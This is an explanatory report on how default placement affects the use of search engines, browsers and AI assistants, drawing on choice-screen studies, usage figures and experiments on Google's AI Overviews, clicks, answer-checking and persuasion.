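Governments have tried changing search defaults on phones. In 2020 DuckDuckGo predicted that Google could lose 20% of the mobile search market if users could choose from a menu, according to Axios' *Google rival's study urges letting mobile users pick search defaults* (2020). DuckDuckGo stood to gain from such a menu, and its forecast was far too high for Europe.

Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, measured the effect of three government interventions on Google's market share. It fell by less than one percentage point in the European Economic Area, and by more than ten points in Russia and in Turkey.

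The interventions differed greatly, as Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2023) explain in an earlier version of the paper. In Europe, Google showed the choice screen only during the setup of new Android devices. At first, rivals had to bid for three places beside Google, and the winners were not necessarily well known. In Russia, existing Android users got the screen too, and it offered Yandex, a popular Russian search engine. Turkey had no choice screen, but its competition authority made Google change its contracts so that phone manufacturers could install a different default.

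Vasquez Duque (2026), in *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two*, argues that people have misread the Russian and Turkish results as proof that choice screens work. Tech Policy Press' *Choice Screen Fever Dream* likewise calls Russia a probable outlier because Yandex is popular there. It also notes that a software bug disabled Microsoft's European browser choice screen for 14 months from February 2011 without anyone noticing.

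The Turkish result fits the experiment fairly well, since manufacturers there could change the default itself. However, Google also removed its shopping comparison service in Turkey during the same period, which could have driven some users away, so the change in defaults may not explain the whole result.

Choice screens for web browsers look more successful. The European Union's Digital Markets Act has required them on phones since March 2024. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared EU countries with 43 others, using data from Mozilla, which makes Firefox. From 15 months after the rule took effect, Firefox had 113% more daily users on iPhones than it would otherwise have had, but only 12% more on Android.

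Apple showed its browser choice screen to existing owners when they opened Safari, its own browser, and later removed the option to postpone the choice. Android's choice screen appeared mainly on new phones. Apple's later version also put the chosen browser in Safari's place at the bottom of the home screen, whereas Chrome usually kept its place on Android. Akesson and colleagues roughly estimate that Firefox use rose by 33% to 68% among Android users who saw a choice screen.

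Two of the researchers work for Mozilla, but Firefox's small user base is a larger obstacle to comparing this result with the search studies. Firefox averaged about 870,000 daily iPhone users across the EU, so it could double its audience while barely reducing Safari's. Similarly, a loss of less than one percentage point for Google could be a large gain for a small search engine.

### Where the comparison with AI assistants breaks down

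Bhargava, Kramer and Wipusinawan (2025) expect companies to fight over defaults for language models and chatbots as they have over search. The comparison seems sound for the assistant opened by a phone's power button. Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot do much the same job, and an owner whose button opens Gemini learns what Gemini is like but nothing about the others.

The default could matter more for assistants than for Google Search, because many phone owners probably don't have a favorite assistant. Vasquez Duque also ran an experiment in which people looked up answers for a trivia game, using either a program they chose or one they got by default. Being the default raised a search engine's chance of being used by close to 50%, except for Google, which gained nothing because most people wanted it anyway. For weather apps, which people care less about, the gain was around 30%.

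Search defaults are a poor comparison for AI Overviews, because a search default selects one of several rival products, whereas Google added overviews to a product people already used. Participants who ended up on Bing could return to Google by changing a setting, and the model's 34% refers to people who never thought to do so. Users can't turn overviews off, so both attentive and inattentive users see them.

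Users can't permanently avoid overviews without giving up Google Search. Suppose the woman who searched for ibuprofen would pay $1 every two weeks to be rid of them. The typical Chrome user in the experiment would need to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks. If she is typical, she would stay with Google and put up with the overviews, even if Bing had no AI answers. Her continued use of Google is therefore very weak evidence of whether she wants overviews.

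Some people may dislike AI answers enough to look elsewhere. According to the technology site Gadget Hacks, US installations of DuckDuckGo's app were on average 18.1% higher from May 20 to 25, 2026, than a week earlier, after Google promoted its AI search features. But installing an app is easier than giving up Google, and a few days of installation figures cannot show how many people stopped using Google.

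Google's default position in Chrome keeps people from trying Bing, but overviews show AI answers even to people who wouldn't have sought them out. If people need to try AI answers to know whether they like them, some skeptics will end up liking them, as many Google users did with Bing, and may go on to use AI Mode or a chatbot. Two weeks is probably enough to learn whether the answers are convenient, but not whether they are accurate, because mistakes are easy to miss.

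## Does default placement change who uses an AI assistant and how much?

Many more people see Google's AI Overviews than open any chatbot. In May 2026 Google said more than 2.5 billion people saw them each month, which Fortune (2026) presented as a sign of how far the company can spread new AI features through products people already have. ChatGPT, which people have to seek out, had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2, according to the research company Sacra. Google and OpenAI count different things, so these figures don't show that default placement doubled the audience.

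### What the companies count

| Assistant | Latest figure in 2026 | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | Over 2.5 billion a month | People who saw one in their search results |
| AI Mode | Over 1 billion a month | People who used it |
| Gemini app | Over 1 billion a month | People who used it |
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion a week | People who used it |
| Muse, Meta's AI agent | Over 10 million in the US and Canada | People who set up an account |

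When Google's figure for AI Overviews users was 1.5 billion, the company told a reporter that it counted people who had seen an overview in their results, according to Engadget's *1.5 billion people see Google's AI Overviews each month*. Google added that the overwhelming majority engaged with the feature in some meaningful way, but that claim is too vague to quantify.

Even people who search very little are likely to be included in that count. If each search has an 18% chance of showing an overview, someone who searches ten times a month has an 86% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.82¹⁰). The count will therefore tend toward the total number of Google Search users, which is over 3 billion according to Thurrott's *Google I/O 2026 Kicks Off With AI Model, Coding, and Agent Updates* (2026).

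A monthly count also makes an app that people rarely open look more popular than a weekly count would. If 40 people use an app every day and 60 use it once a month, its monthly count is 100, but only about 54 people open it in a typical week. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that the Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October. ChatGPT's monthly count must be at least as high as its weekly one, so its lead over Gemini is probably larger than the gap between the two published numbers.

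Some announcements fit neither scale. OpenAI said that its models reached "more than one billion active users", but the statement CTV News quoted did not specify the period over which those users were active.

Use of Meta's built-in assistant is the hardest to estimate. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Meta's apps averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter, but that is at most the number of people who could come across the assistant on a given day. The 10 million accounts are for Muse, a separate product that people have to sign up for.

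### Why ChatGPT is still ahead

Default placement alone does not determine which AI assistants people use most. ChatGPT is more widely used than the assistants built into phones, office programs and messaging apps. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, 44% said they used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Microsoft's Copilot and 14% Meta AI, according to Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026). The Meta AI figure could be low because some people may have used it inside WhatsApp without learning its name, but the undercount would have to be very large to explain the 30-point gap with ChatGPT.

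Android, like Google Search, has over 3 billion users. Even if every monthly user of the Gemini app had an Android phone, roughly two-thirds of Android users would not use the app in a given month. Some have phones that cannot run Gemini, but many presumably can open an assistant with the power button and don't.

ChatGPT users also seem to use their assistant more than users of other assistants do. When ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users, OpenAI said that people spent four times as long on it as on the next largest AI app. This is the company's claim about its own product, and the lead has since narrowed. Comscore, which measures online audiences, estimated that ChatGPT's share of the prompts Americans sent to seven assistants fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore did not publish the size of its panels or a margin of error.

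Default placement may have contributed to Gemini's growth, but so may better models, and total user counts don't show how much each contributed. Google began removing the older Google Assistant from Android phones in September 2026, which allows a rough check. If many owners started using Gemini because it was the only Google assistant left, the app's user count should have jumped. The count was 900 million in May, 950 million in July and just over a billion in October, so growth did not visibly speed up. But the removal took several weeks, and the October figure may be too early to show its full effect.

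ChatGPT also had a head start. OpenAI launched it in November 2022, and many people had probably settled on it before a rival appeared on their phone. Its size shows that a product people want can attract many users without default placement, but Vasquez Duque's trivia experiment suggests that placement does help a product they want less.

### Having a button and using it

Google has also added assistants that do nothing until someone opens them. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), told investors that more than 140 million people had used Ask YouTube on the site's watch page in June. The feature answers questions about the video on the screen. YouTube has over 3 billion users, so about one in twenty used it. Some viewers may not have had the button, and viewers often have no question about what they are watching. Still, placing the assistant in such a popular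 product led only a small share of its audience to use it.

AI Mode has done much better, with a monthly audience about a third the size of Google Search's. People come to a search page with a question in mind, so an assistant is probably more useful to them there than beside a video. But the AI Mode figure will become harder to interpret. Google has merged AI Mode and AI Overviews into what Pichai called "one seamless Search experience", so some people will end up in AI Mode without meaning to.

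Office software also raises the question of how many people who have an assistant use it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work, including 43% of workers aged 30 to 49 and 18% of those 65 and older. These figures combine people whose employer installed an assistant with people who opened ChatGPT on their own, so they cannot show how many workers ignore a Copilot button. An employer could find out by randomly choosing which staff get the assistant first, then recording who opens it and how often. Random selection matters because staff who volunteer for a new tool are likely to be the keenest.

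In the same survey, men are more likely than women to use Copilot (22% against 13%) but equally likely to use ChatGPT. The Copilot gap could reflect who has Microsoft's programs at work, what their jobs involve, or how they respond to the button.

### How many searches show an overview?

Estimates of how often a search returns an AI overview vary widely. Xu and colleagues ran trending queries through a crawler in spring 2026 and got an overview for 13.7% of them. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) found overviews for 18% of searches made by a panel of 900 American adults in March 2025. In Agarwal and Sen's 2026 field experiment with people searching on desktop computers, the figure was about 42%.

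The choice of queries explains some of the difference. Just over half of the trending queries were about sports, where overviews were uncommon. Excluding sports queries raises the rate in Xu and colleagues' data to 17.8%, almost the same as the panel's. Some of that agreement is probably coincidence, because the two studies were a year apart and Google was expanding the feature. Trending queries also repeat from day to day, and counting each one once raises the overall rate from 13.7% to 16.0%.

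Phrasing explains some of the rest. Questions produced an overview 64.7% of the time and other queries 9.5%. If *q* is the share of searches phrased as questions, the expected rate is

9.5% + 55.2% × *q*

Only 7.6% of the trending queries were questions, which gives the 13.7% rate. For phrasing alone to raise the rate to 42%, almost 60% of searches would have to be questions, which seems far too many. Longer queries would also raise the rate a little, since overviews appeared for 58.1% of queries with six or more words and only 3.4% of those with two. But even if the sample had contained equal numbers of queries with one, two, three, four, five, and six or more words, the rate would have been only about 23%.

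The rest may come from the subjects people search for. Google says it holds back overviews on rapidly changing topics. Trending queries are often about the day's news, while people at home look up recipes, symptoms and household repairs. The rule clearly has exceptions, because the crawler's rate rose to 32.1% on April 2, the day of the Artemis II launch. The crawler also used a browser with no history for every query, and Google may treat regular users differently.

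The panel's 18% is also flawed, because Chapekis and colleagues recorded people's searches in March but collected the results pages on April 10 and 11. The figure therefore reflects what Google showed for those searches up to six weeks later. The 42% is probably the best of the three estimates for ordinary searching on a computer in 2026, and the 13.7% is the right figure for trending topics.

AI summaries appeared on fewer than one search in five, but they reached most searchers within a month. EMARKETER's *Most consumers are seeing AI summaries in search results* reports that 58% of American adults saw at least one that March. Only 647 of the 900 people in the panel visited a Google results page, and about four in five of those 647 saw a summary.

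### Which searchers see them?

Two people who search equally often can see very different numbers of overviews. At the rates in Xu and colleagues' sample, a hundred two-word queries would produce about three overviews, while a hundred queries of six or more words would produce 58. Queries beginning with "how" also produced overviews more often than those beginning with "who" (84.3% versus 47.9%), perhaps because a name is easy to supply without a summary.

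In August 2025, 62% of adults under 30 said they often came across AI summaries in search results, compared with 23% of those 65 and older, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*. The figure was 57% for college graduates and 38% for people with less education. These answers do not support Xu and colleagues' suggestion that inexperienced searchers see more overviews.

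But these people reported only what they had noticed. Older searchers might get just as many overviews and mistake them for ordinary results. In the same survey, 13% of adults were unsure how often they saw AI summaries. When Gottfried and colleagues asked people to name the first kind of AI that came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots and 3% search engines, so many people may not think of search pages as using AI.

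People also have trouble remembering how often they see AI summaries. In a July 2025 Verasight poll, 44% of respondents said they had seen one on every or almost every search in the past week. Given the rates measured in browsing records, most of them were probably overestimating. Browsing records broken down by age and education would be a better test of who gets overviews than either the crawler or the surveys.

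### Who reads summaries and who chooses a chatbot?

Pew's February 2026 survey asked the same people whether they ever read AI summaries at the top of search results and whether they ever used a chatbot. The last column in this table is the smallest share of each group that could be reading summaries without using a chatbot. For example, if 60% read summaries and 49% use chatbots, at least 11% must read summaries but not use chatbots.

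| Age | Read AI summaries | Not sure | Use a chatbot | Read summaries only (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 72% | 7% | 66% | 6% |
| 30–49 | 68% | 9% | 61% | 7% |
| 50–64 | 59% | 10% | 42% | 17% |
| 65 and older | 38% | 14% | 23% | 15% |
| All adults | 60% | 10% | 49% | 11% |

Default placement adds the most users among people over 50, who are less likely to seek out an assistant. This narrows the age gap but does not close it. Adults under 30 are 2.9 times as likely as those 65 and older to use a chatbot, and 1.9 times as likely to read AI summaries. Nearly half of the oldest group say they do not read the summaries, so putting one at the top of the page does not ensure that people read it, or at least that they are aware of reading it.

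Chatbot use also rises with income, from 41% of lower-income adults to 66% of upper-income adults. Placement may matter more for people with lower incomes, as it does for older people, but this is uncertain because people with different levels of education notice summaries at different rates.

Six in ten people who don't use chatbots told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason, and worries about privacy and accuracy came next. Fewer than a third said that not knowing how to use one was a major reason. About seven in ten said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next year, and only 5% thought it highly likely. Yet at least 11% of all adults read AI summaries but don't use chatbots, which is about a fifth of the 51% who don't use chatbots.

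Disapproval of AI is a poor predictor of who uses it, at least by age. Adults under 30 are the most likely to expect AI to harm society, at 48%, but they are also the most likely to use a chatbot and to read AI summaries.

### How much of this use is unintended?

Asking whether people ever read AI summaries doesn't show how often they do. Surveys that asked about habits got varied answers, partly because they worded the question differently. In May 2025, 58% of American adults told Morning Consult that they referred to AI summaries in a typical search at least as often as they scrolled down to the standard results. Only 10% said they always relied on the summary alone. YouGov found that 67% of people noticed summaries sometimes or often, but 38% read them in half or more of their searches. That last figure was 59% for people born between 1997 and 2012 and 17% for baby boomers (born between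 1946 and 1964). Older people who read AI answers because of default placement therefore probably read them infrequently.

Many people would also prefer fewer summaries. In Verasight's survey, 22% said they would turn them off for all searches and 28% for some. Far fewer might actually do it, since saying so takes no effort and many people in the search-engine experiments never got around to changing a setting they disliked. People who want the summaries gone and still see them are the clearest case of unwanted exposure.

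Pew's figures give a rough estimate of how many AI assistant users default placement adds in the United States. Chatbots alone are used by 49% of adults, and counting people who read AI summaries raises the share of users to at least 60%, or about a fifth more people. Among those 65 and older, it rises from 23% to at least 38%, an increase of about two-thirds. The true increases are probably larger. If reading summaries were unrelated to using chatbots, about 31% of adults would read summaries but not use chatbots. People who like one probably tend to like the other, so the true share is likely between the 11% minimum and 31%.

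Some of these people would have started using AI without Google's AI Overviews. Chatbot use rose from 33% of adults in 2024 to 49% in 2026, and from 12% to 23% among those 65 and older, although Pew changed its question slightly between those years. Late adoption will probably close part of the gap, as it did with pensions. Overviews may have caused some of the rise in chatbot use, or slowed it by making a separate chatbot seem unnecessary.

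Users' intent can also change with experience. The woman who searched for ibuprofen did not ask for an AI answer the first time. If she learns that full questions usually produce one and deliberately phrases her next search that way, she has begun to choose the assistant. Google counts her among the people who see overviews in both cases.

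## Do people check an AI answer they did not ask for?

Agarwal and Sen (2026) found in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* that people opened no outside site after 72% of searches that showed an AI Overview. When a browser extension secretly removed the overview, people still opened no site after 54% of comparable searches. The overview therefore seems to be the reason people opened no site in only about 18 of every 100 searches that showed one. In another 54, they would probably have opened none anyway, perhaps because the text under a link had already told them enough or because they decided to rephrase the search.

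### An experiment with hidden overviews

Agarwal and Sen recruited Americans through Prolific in January 2026. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, on a desktop computer they used for more than filling in surveys. According to PPC Land, 3,710 people started the screening survey and 1,065 took part. The preregistered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), called for about 1,500.

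Participants installed the extension, which put each of them into one of three groups at random:

- 396 people saw Google as usual, including any overviews.
- 374 people saw Google without overviews. The extension deleted each one as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the space.
- 295 people went to AI Mode whenever they searched.

The extension then tracked them for two weeks. Afterward, more than 95% of people in the first two groups said they had noticed no change or were not sure, so few of them could have adjusted their behavior to suit the researchers.

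The extension also noted which searches would have had an overview, even when it hid one. That allowed Agarwal and Sen to compare the same kind of search with and without an overview. They released a draft in April 2026 and revised it in June, with very similar results:

| Searches for which Google had an overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Organic clicks per search, April draft | 0.38 | 0.61 |
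| Organic clicks per search, June revision | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Zero-click searches, April draft | 72% | 54% |
| Zero-click searches, June revision | 73% | 54% |

*The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that overviews cut organic clicks by 39.8% and raised zero-click searches by 34.5%, revised from 38% and 33% in the April draft. A search counts as zero-click if it leads to no organic click, even if the person clicks an ad or switches to Google's image results.

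On searches that had no overview to hide, the two groups clicked at almost the same rate, 0.63 and 0.66 clicks per search in the April draft. This is good evidence that the extension did not change people's behavior in some other way. Ad clicks did not change either, though people clicked ads so rarely that the experiment could have missed a small effect.

People who saw overviews did not make up for the lost clicks by searching more. They made an average of 98 searches in two weeks, which was not measurably different from the other group's total. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it clicked through to about 16 outside pages each, compared with about 24 for people who did not see it.

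Two weeks may be too short for people to learn to scroll past overviews. In Seufert's podcast *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Sen said that about 60% of participants kept the extension after the study had paid them. The researchers then swapped the two groups, hiding overviews from people who had seen them and restoring them for the others, and found similar results. But overviews had been around for more than a year and a half, so most participants had probably formed their habits before the study began.

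### The top of the page

More than 80% of the overviews in the April draft appeared above all the ordinary results, and these accounted for nearly all of the drop in organic clicks. With the overview at the top, people made 0.32 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.60 when the extension hid it. When the overview was further down, they made 0.68 with it shown and 0.69 with it hidden.

Google chooses the position, so the lower overviews may have appeared on searches where people wanted a website. But with overviews hidden, people clicked at fairly similar rates on both kinds of search (0.60 and 0.69), which suggests the position itself matters. A proper test would randomize the position of the same overview.

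Clicks on the first ordinary result fell the most, from 0.23 per search to 0.12 when an overview appeared above it. That result would be the most convenient page to open for someone who wanted to check the overview against another source.

The June revision also separates searches by purpose. Informational searches, made to find something out, were 71% of the total, and hiding the overview added 0.26 clicks per search that would otherwise have shown one. PPC Land reports no clear effect on searches for a particular website or searches related to buying something, but there were fewer of these. The woman's question about ibuprofen was an informational search, the kind on which overviews make the most difference.

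### Who stops clicking?

Hiding overviews added about 0.32 clicks per search for people over 37, the median age, and 0.18 for younger people. It added 0.28 for people who were comfortable using AI tools and 0.15 for those who were less comfortable. Agarwal and Sen suggest that older people and people comfortable with AI may rely more on overviews.

This explanation is plausible for people comfortable with AI, who clicked about as often as everyone else when overviews were hidden and noticeably less often when overviews were shown. It fits the age difference less well. Older people clicked more than younger people without overviews and about equally often with them. Their clicks therefore fell more, but these results do not show that they are less likely than younger people to open a page after seeing an AI answer.

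Neither difference is very secure, because the study compared people on five characteristics and both results only moderately clear the usual threshold for statistical significance. Gender and race made little difference, and the effect of trust in AI-generated information was too uncertain to establish.

The experiment also left out phones, where checking may take more effort. Chapekis and colleagues note that an overview on a phone may show no sources until the reader taps "Show more", whereas a desktop page highlights up to three.

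### Satisfaction and the AI Mode group

At the end of the two weeks, people with and without overviews were equally satisfied with Google, giving it average scores of about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it.

In the interview with Seufert, Agarwal suggested that people pay attention to whatever is at the top of the page, and that they are just as happy to visit a website if there is no overview to answer their question. He also warned that people might not remember a small gain in convenience two weeks later. This seems fair, since a few seconds saved on each search might never affect a rating out of five.

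These ratings also cannot measure whether people got correct answers, because someone who believes a wrong overview or website has no reason to rate its quality lower.

Many people in the third group, who were sent to AI Mode, uninstalled the extension or got around it, some by installing another extension that forced Google to show only web links. Those who stayed rated their overall satisfaction 1.14 points lower than the ordinary group did, the quality of information 1.15 points lower and the ease of finding it 0.87 points lower, according to PPC Land's account of the June revision. The true drop may be larger, because the people who disliked AI Mode most had probably left.

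The people who found workarounds worked to avoid a default that bothered them, unlike those who never got around to leaving Bing. But the extension used AI Mode for everything, even when someone only wanted to reach a familiar website, so the ratings are weak evidence about people who open AI Mode by choice.

AI Mode users also visited fewer websites. In the April draft, they made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.52 in the ordinary group. The real gap may be wider, because Agarwal and Sen counted a whole AI Mode conversation, including follow-up questions, as one search. They treat the result as exploratory because many people dropped out.

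### Clicks outside the experiment

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses ordinary browsing records and reports that people clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

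These figures alone cannot show that the summaries caused the difference. Questions are more likely to get a summary, and someone who asks when a film came out may need only a date and leave without clicking, whether or not a summary appears. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and phrasing of each search and for individual habits, and the difference remained. Among searches that were neither questions nor sentences, the odds of clicking a result were about half as high when a summary appeared. They still make no causal claim, since two searches of the same length can have very different purposes. Because the results pages were collected after a delay, some people may also not have seen the summary recorded for their search.

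Google dismissed the study for its "flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land. The experiment has since weakened that objection, because it found a reduction of about 40% under random assignment, close to the 47% gap in the browsing data.

The overall click rates are much further apart. People in the experiment's ordinary group clicked through to an outside site after about 40% of their searches, far more than in the browsing data. Pew Research Center probably missed many visits because it counted only the next page a person opened, and only if that page matched a link collected later. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites a third estimate that is closer to the experiment's, from the market research company SparkToro, in which as many as 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a visit to an outside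 site.

The studies' figures for clicks on cited sources are closer than they look, because one is a share of clicks and the other a share of visits. Agarwal and Sen report that about 8% of clicks came from citations in overviews, which Sen described to Seufert as higher than the figure in the browsing data. In those data, people clicked a source in the summary on 1% of visits and an ordinary result on another 8%, so roughly one click in nine came from the summary.

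People who open a page after seeing an AI overview usually pick an ordinary search result rather than a source the overview cites. If that page is accurate and covers the same point, it can reveal that the overview is false. But readers are unlikely to notice when a cited source doesn't support the overview's claim, because they haven't opened that source.

### Lost visits to Wikipedia

Wikipedia traffic can be used to estimate the effect across far more searches. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) compared search-engine visits to about half a million English articles with visits to their German versions, and did the same for a similar number of English articles and their French versions. The comparison covered the periods before and after May 2024, when Google launched overviews in the United States. A worldwide change in interest in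 a subject should affect both languages, so a drop only in English suggests another cause, such as the overviews.

Search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French ones. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculate that this amounts to about 100 million fewer visits a month.

A 5% fall is compatible with the much larger effect in the experiment because the Wikipedia data include searches that had no overview and readers in countries that did not yet have the feature. If overviews appeared on 18% of searches and cut clicks from those searches by 40%, the total loss would be about 7% even if every reader were in the United States.

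The size of the effect on Wikipedia is less certain than its direction. A comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period showed a fall of 16.5%, but the Japanese edition has a rather different audience. The main results would also become uncertain if, for reasons unrelated to the launch, the language editions had diverged after it by much more than 40% of their largest earlier divergence. Faster adoption of ChatGPT among English speakers, for example, could have contributed to this.

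### When researchers know the answer is wrong

None of these studies recorded whether the AI answers were right, so they cannot show whether people check wrong answers more often than correct ones. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested this by giving 199 people six multiple-choice questions and automatically displaying a chatbot's answer to each. Three of the chatbot's answers were correct and three were wrong, with the wrong ones chosen at random for each person.

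One question was which animals, other than primates, were the first to show that they could recognize themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, but some participants saw the chatbot's wrong answer, "Asian elephants". Participants could ask the chatbot follow-up questions, press a button for ordinary Google results or use any other source. They earned a small bonus for accuracy, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

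On each question, a little over 60% of people opened at least one page. Most of the 199 participants behaved the same way on every question, with 82 visiting ordinary websites for all six and 63 for none. People who reported more trust in chatbots were much less likely to visit one of these websites. But the researchers asked about trust at the end, so some people may have trusted chatbots less because they had just caught one making mistakes.

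In Yazan and colleagues' study, people were not measurably more likely to check wrong answers than correct ones. This is the study's most worrying result, because checking can't protect people very well if they do it equally often either way. But the researchers adjusted for how hard each person thought the question was for the chatbot, which they asked about after the person had answered. If a suspicious answer made a question seem harder, that adjustment could have hidden some of people's reaction to it.

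Checking also helped less than one might expect. People who opened more ordinary web pages were no more likely to choose the correct answer. People who consulted other AI tools more often did better overall, and Yazan and colleagues suggest this as an alternative way to verify answers. But individuals did no better on questions where they used those tools more than they usually did. The advantage may therefore come from the kind of people who use other AI tools, so the experiment is weak evidence that using them would help anyone else.

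The questions made checking unusually hard because the researchers chose subjects on which websites disagree and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common mistakes in search results. Someone who looked up the mirror question could easily find a page about elephants. People may also open more pages when they are struggling, which would make checking look less useful than it is. Checking should work better when reliable pages agree, as they often do about common medicines.

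People who were more familiar with AI terms such as "hallucination" were no more likely to check, but they did better when the chatbot was wrong. Perhaps they were better at judging what they found when they checked.

Participants whose chatbot used emojis and friendly language were more likely to agree with its wrong answers. Agreement with its correct answers rose by a similar amount, although that result fell just short of statistical significance. Friendliness may therefore make people agree more in general. It had no clear effect on how many questions participants got right.

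Participants probably checked answers much more often than they would in everyday life. They knew researchers were tracking them, had a search button beside the answer and could earn money by being right. People in the field experiment also knew researchers were tracking them, but they did their own searches and earned nothing extra for finding correct answers. Only 28% of their searches with an overview led to an outside page, and many of those visits may have had nothing to do with checking.

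### Two explanations for a missing click

When someone sees an AI overview and opens no pages, the answer may have been correct and sufficient. Many questions can be answered in a sentence, and opening a page to confirm the answer would waste time. This explanation fits the unchanged satisfaction ratings and the concentration of lost clicks in informational searches.

Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how long people spent on pages, or in how often they left quickly, when overviews were hidden rather than shown. If overviews mainly removed pointless visits, hiding them should have brought back many visits that ended within seconds. Google has argued that the clicks people still make after seeing an overview are of higher quality, but this result suggests that overviews replace some visits in which people would have read the page. Those people might still have learned everything they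 needed from the overview.

The other explanation is that people accepted the answer without knowing whether it was right. The chatbot study supports this, because participants had fixed habits and did not check more when the chatbot was wrong. Clicks fell more among people comfortable with AI, which also fits this explanation, though those people may be better at judging when an overview is enough.

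Both explanations can apply to the same missing click, because a person can accept an answer without checking it and be right. Suppose 100 people each see an overview, ten of the overviews are wrong, and 72 people leave without opening a page. If people click equally often whatever the quality of the answer, about seven of the ten who saw a wrong answer will be among those 72. If they can sense that an answer is wrong, perhaps only two or three will be.

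Some people will also leave without having read the overview, and others will check it offline, for example with a pharmacist.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by repeating the field experiment and saving the text of every overview, including the hidden ones. Experts could then grade the overviews without knowing what each person did next. Researchers could compare how much overviews reduce clicks when they are correct and when they are wrong, using the group with hidden overviews to measure how often people click without seeing one. They would need this baseline because difficult questions may produce both more errors and more clicks.

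If wrong overviews reduced clicks as much as correct ones, people would not be noticing the errors in time to check them. Researchers could give people a short survey after a few searches, asking what they now believed, whether the overview had influenced that belief, and whether they had checked it elsewhere or planned to.

This would still not show whether people check an answer less because they did not ask for it. The field experiment compared having an overview with not having one, and everyone in the chatbot study got an answer automatically. To isolate this effect, researchers could have the extension occasionally ask people whether they want an AI answer, then show or hide it at random regardless of their reply. They could then compare how much an overview reduces clicks among people who wanted one and people who did not.

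## Does placement change what people believe and how much they trust the answer?

An AI answer can change a reader's mind even if she doesn't click a link or check anything. *Persuasion* is a shift in what someone believes or favors toward what she has read. *Trust* is her expectation that the answer, or the assistant that wrote it, is reliable. Either can occur without the other. For example, someone who distrusts AI may still be a little more worried about artificial sweeteners after reading an AI overview. Neither is a mistake in itself, and accepting an answer is overreliance only when the answer is wrong.

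Experiments show that adding an AI summary to a results page persuades people, and that putting it at the top probably persuades them slightly more. They have not shown that placing the summary higher makes people trust it more. People accept many wrong answers when the AI's answer appears automatically, and nearly as many when they have to request it. Automatic display therefore seems to increase overreliance mainly by reaching people who would not have asked.

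### Summaries on a mock search page

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested persuasion on 2,004 American adults. (A different Xu team measured how often overviews appear.) Each person looked at a made-up results page about raw milk, fluoride in tap water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page listed twelve results in random order. Four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral.

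For about 1,600 people, the page also had a 100-word AI summary, either at the top or in the middle. A language model had written it from the same twelve results, with instructions to emphasize only the benefits or only the harms. The other 396 people saw the results without a summary.

The summaries changed opinions even though they added no information to the results. People rated the food or practice on six-point scales, such as from harmful to beneficial. Summaries of benefits raised the average rating by 0.38 points and summaries of harms lowered it by 0.40, each about a quarter of a standard deviation. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a summary of benefits was more favorable than about 60% of those who saw no summary.

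| Shift toward the summary's side, in standard deviations | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, summary compared with none | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intention to act, summary compared with none | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Policy support, summary compared with none | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Attitude, top compared with middle | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Intention to act, top compared with middle | 0.08 | 0.11 |
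| Policy support, top compared with middle | −0.02 | 0.07 |

Summaries also affected what people intended to do and which rules they supported, but most of the evidence for this comes from summaries of harms. Summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either outcome by themselves, though the difference between the two kinds could be due to chance.

Whether a summary appeared mattered more than where it appeared. Moving it from the middle of the page to the top shifted attitudes a little further, but had no clear effect on intentions or policy support. If the overall effect on attitudes is the average for the two positions, a summary in the middle was still half to two-thirds as persuasive as one at the top. In Agarwal and Sen's field experiment, overviews further down the page hardly reduced clicks. A summary lower on the page might therefore influence people's opinions without a noticeable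 effect on clicks. But participants in the mock search were told to look through the page, and someone searching at home may never scroll that far.

Xu, Dash and colleagues found no increase in trust when a summary appeared at the top of the page. An increase would be expected if people took that position as a sign of the search engine's endorsement. Position also had no measurable effect on how useful people found the summary or whether they would turn the feature off.

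People who generally trusted AI more were more easily persuaded, at least on some outcomes. Summaries of benefits also had more influence on people who knew little about the topic, while familiarity had no consistent effect on how much summaries of harms influenced people. Both patterns are tentative because participants rated their trust and familiarity after seeing the page, which could have affected their ratings. If these patterns hold, the woman who searched for ibuprofen would be fairly easy to persuade, because she didn't already know the answer.

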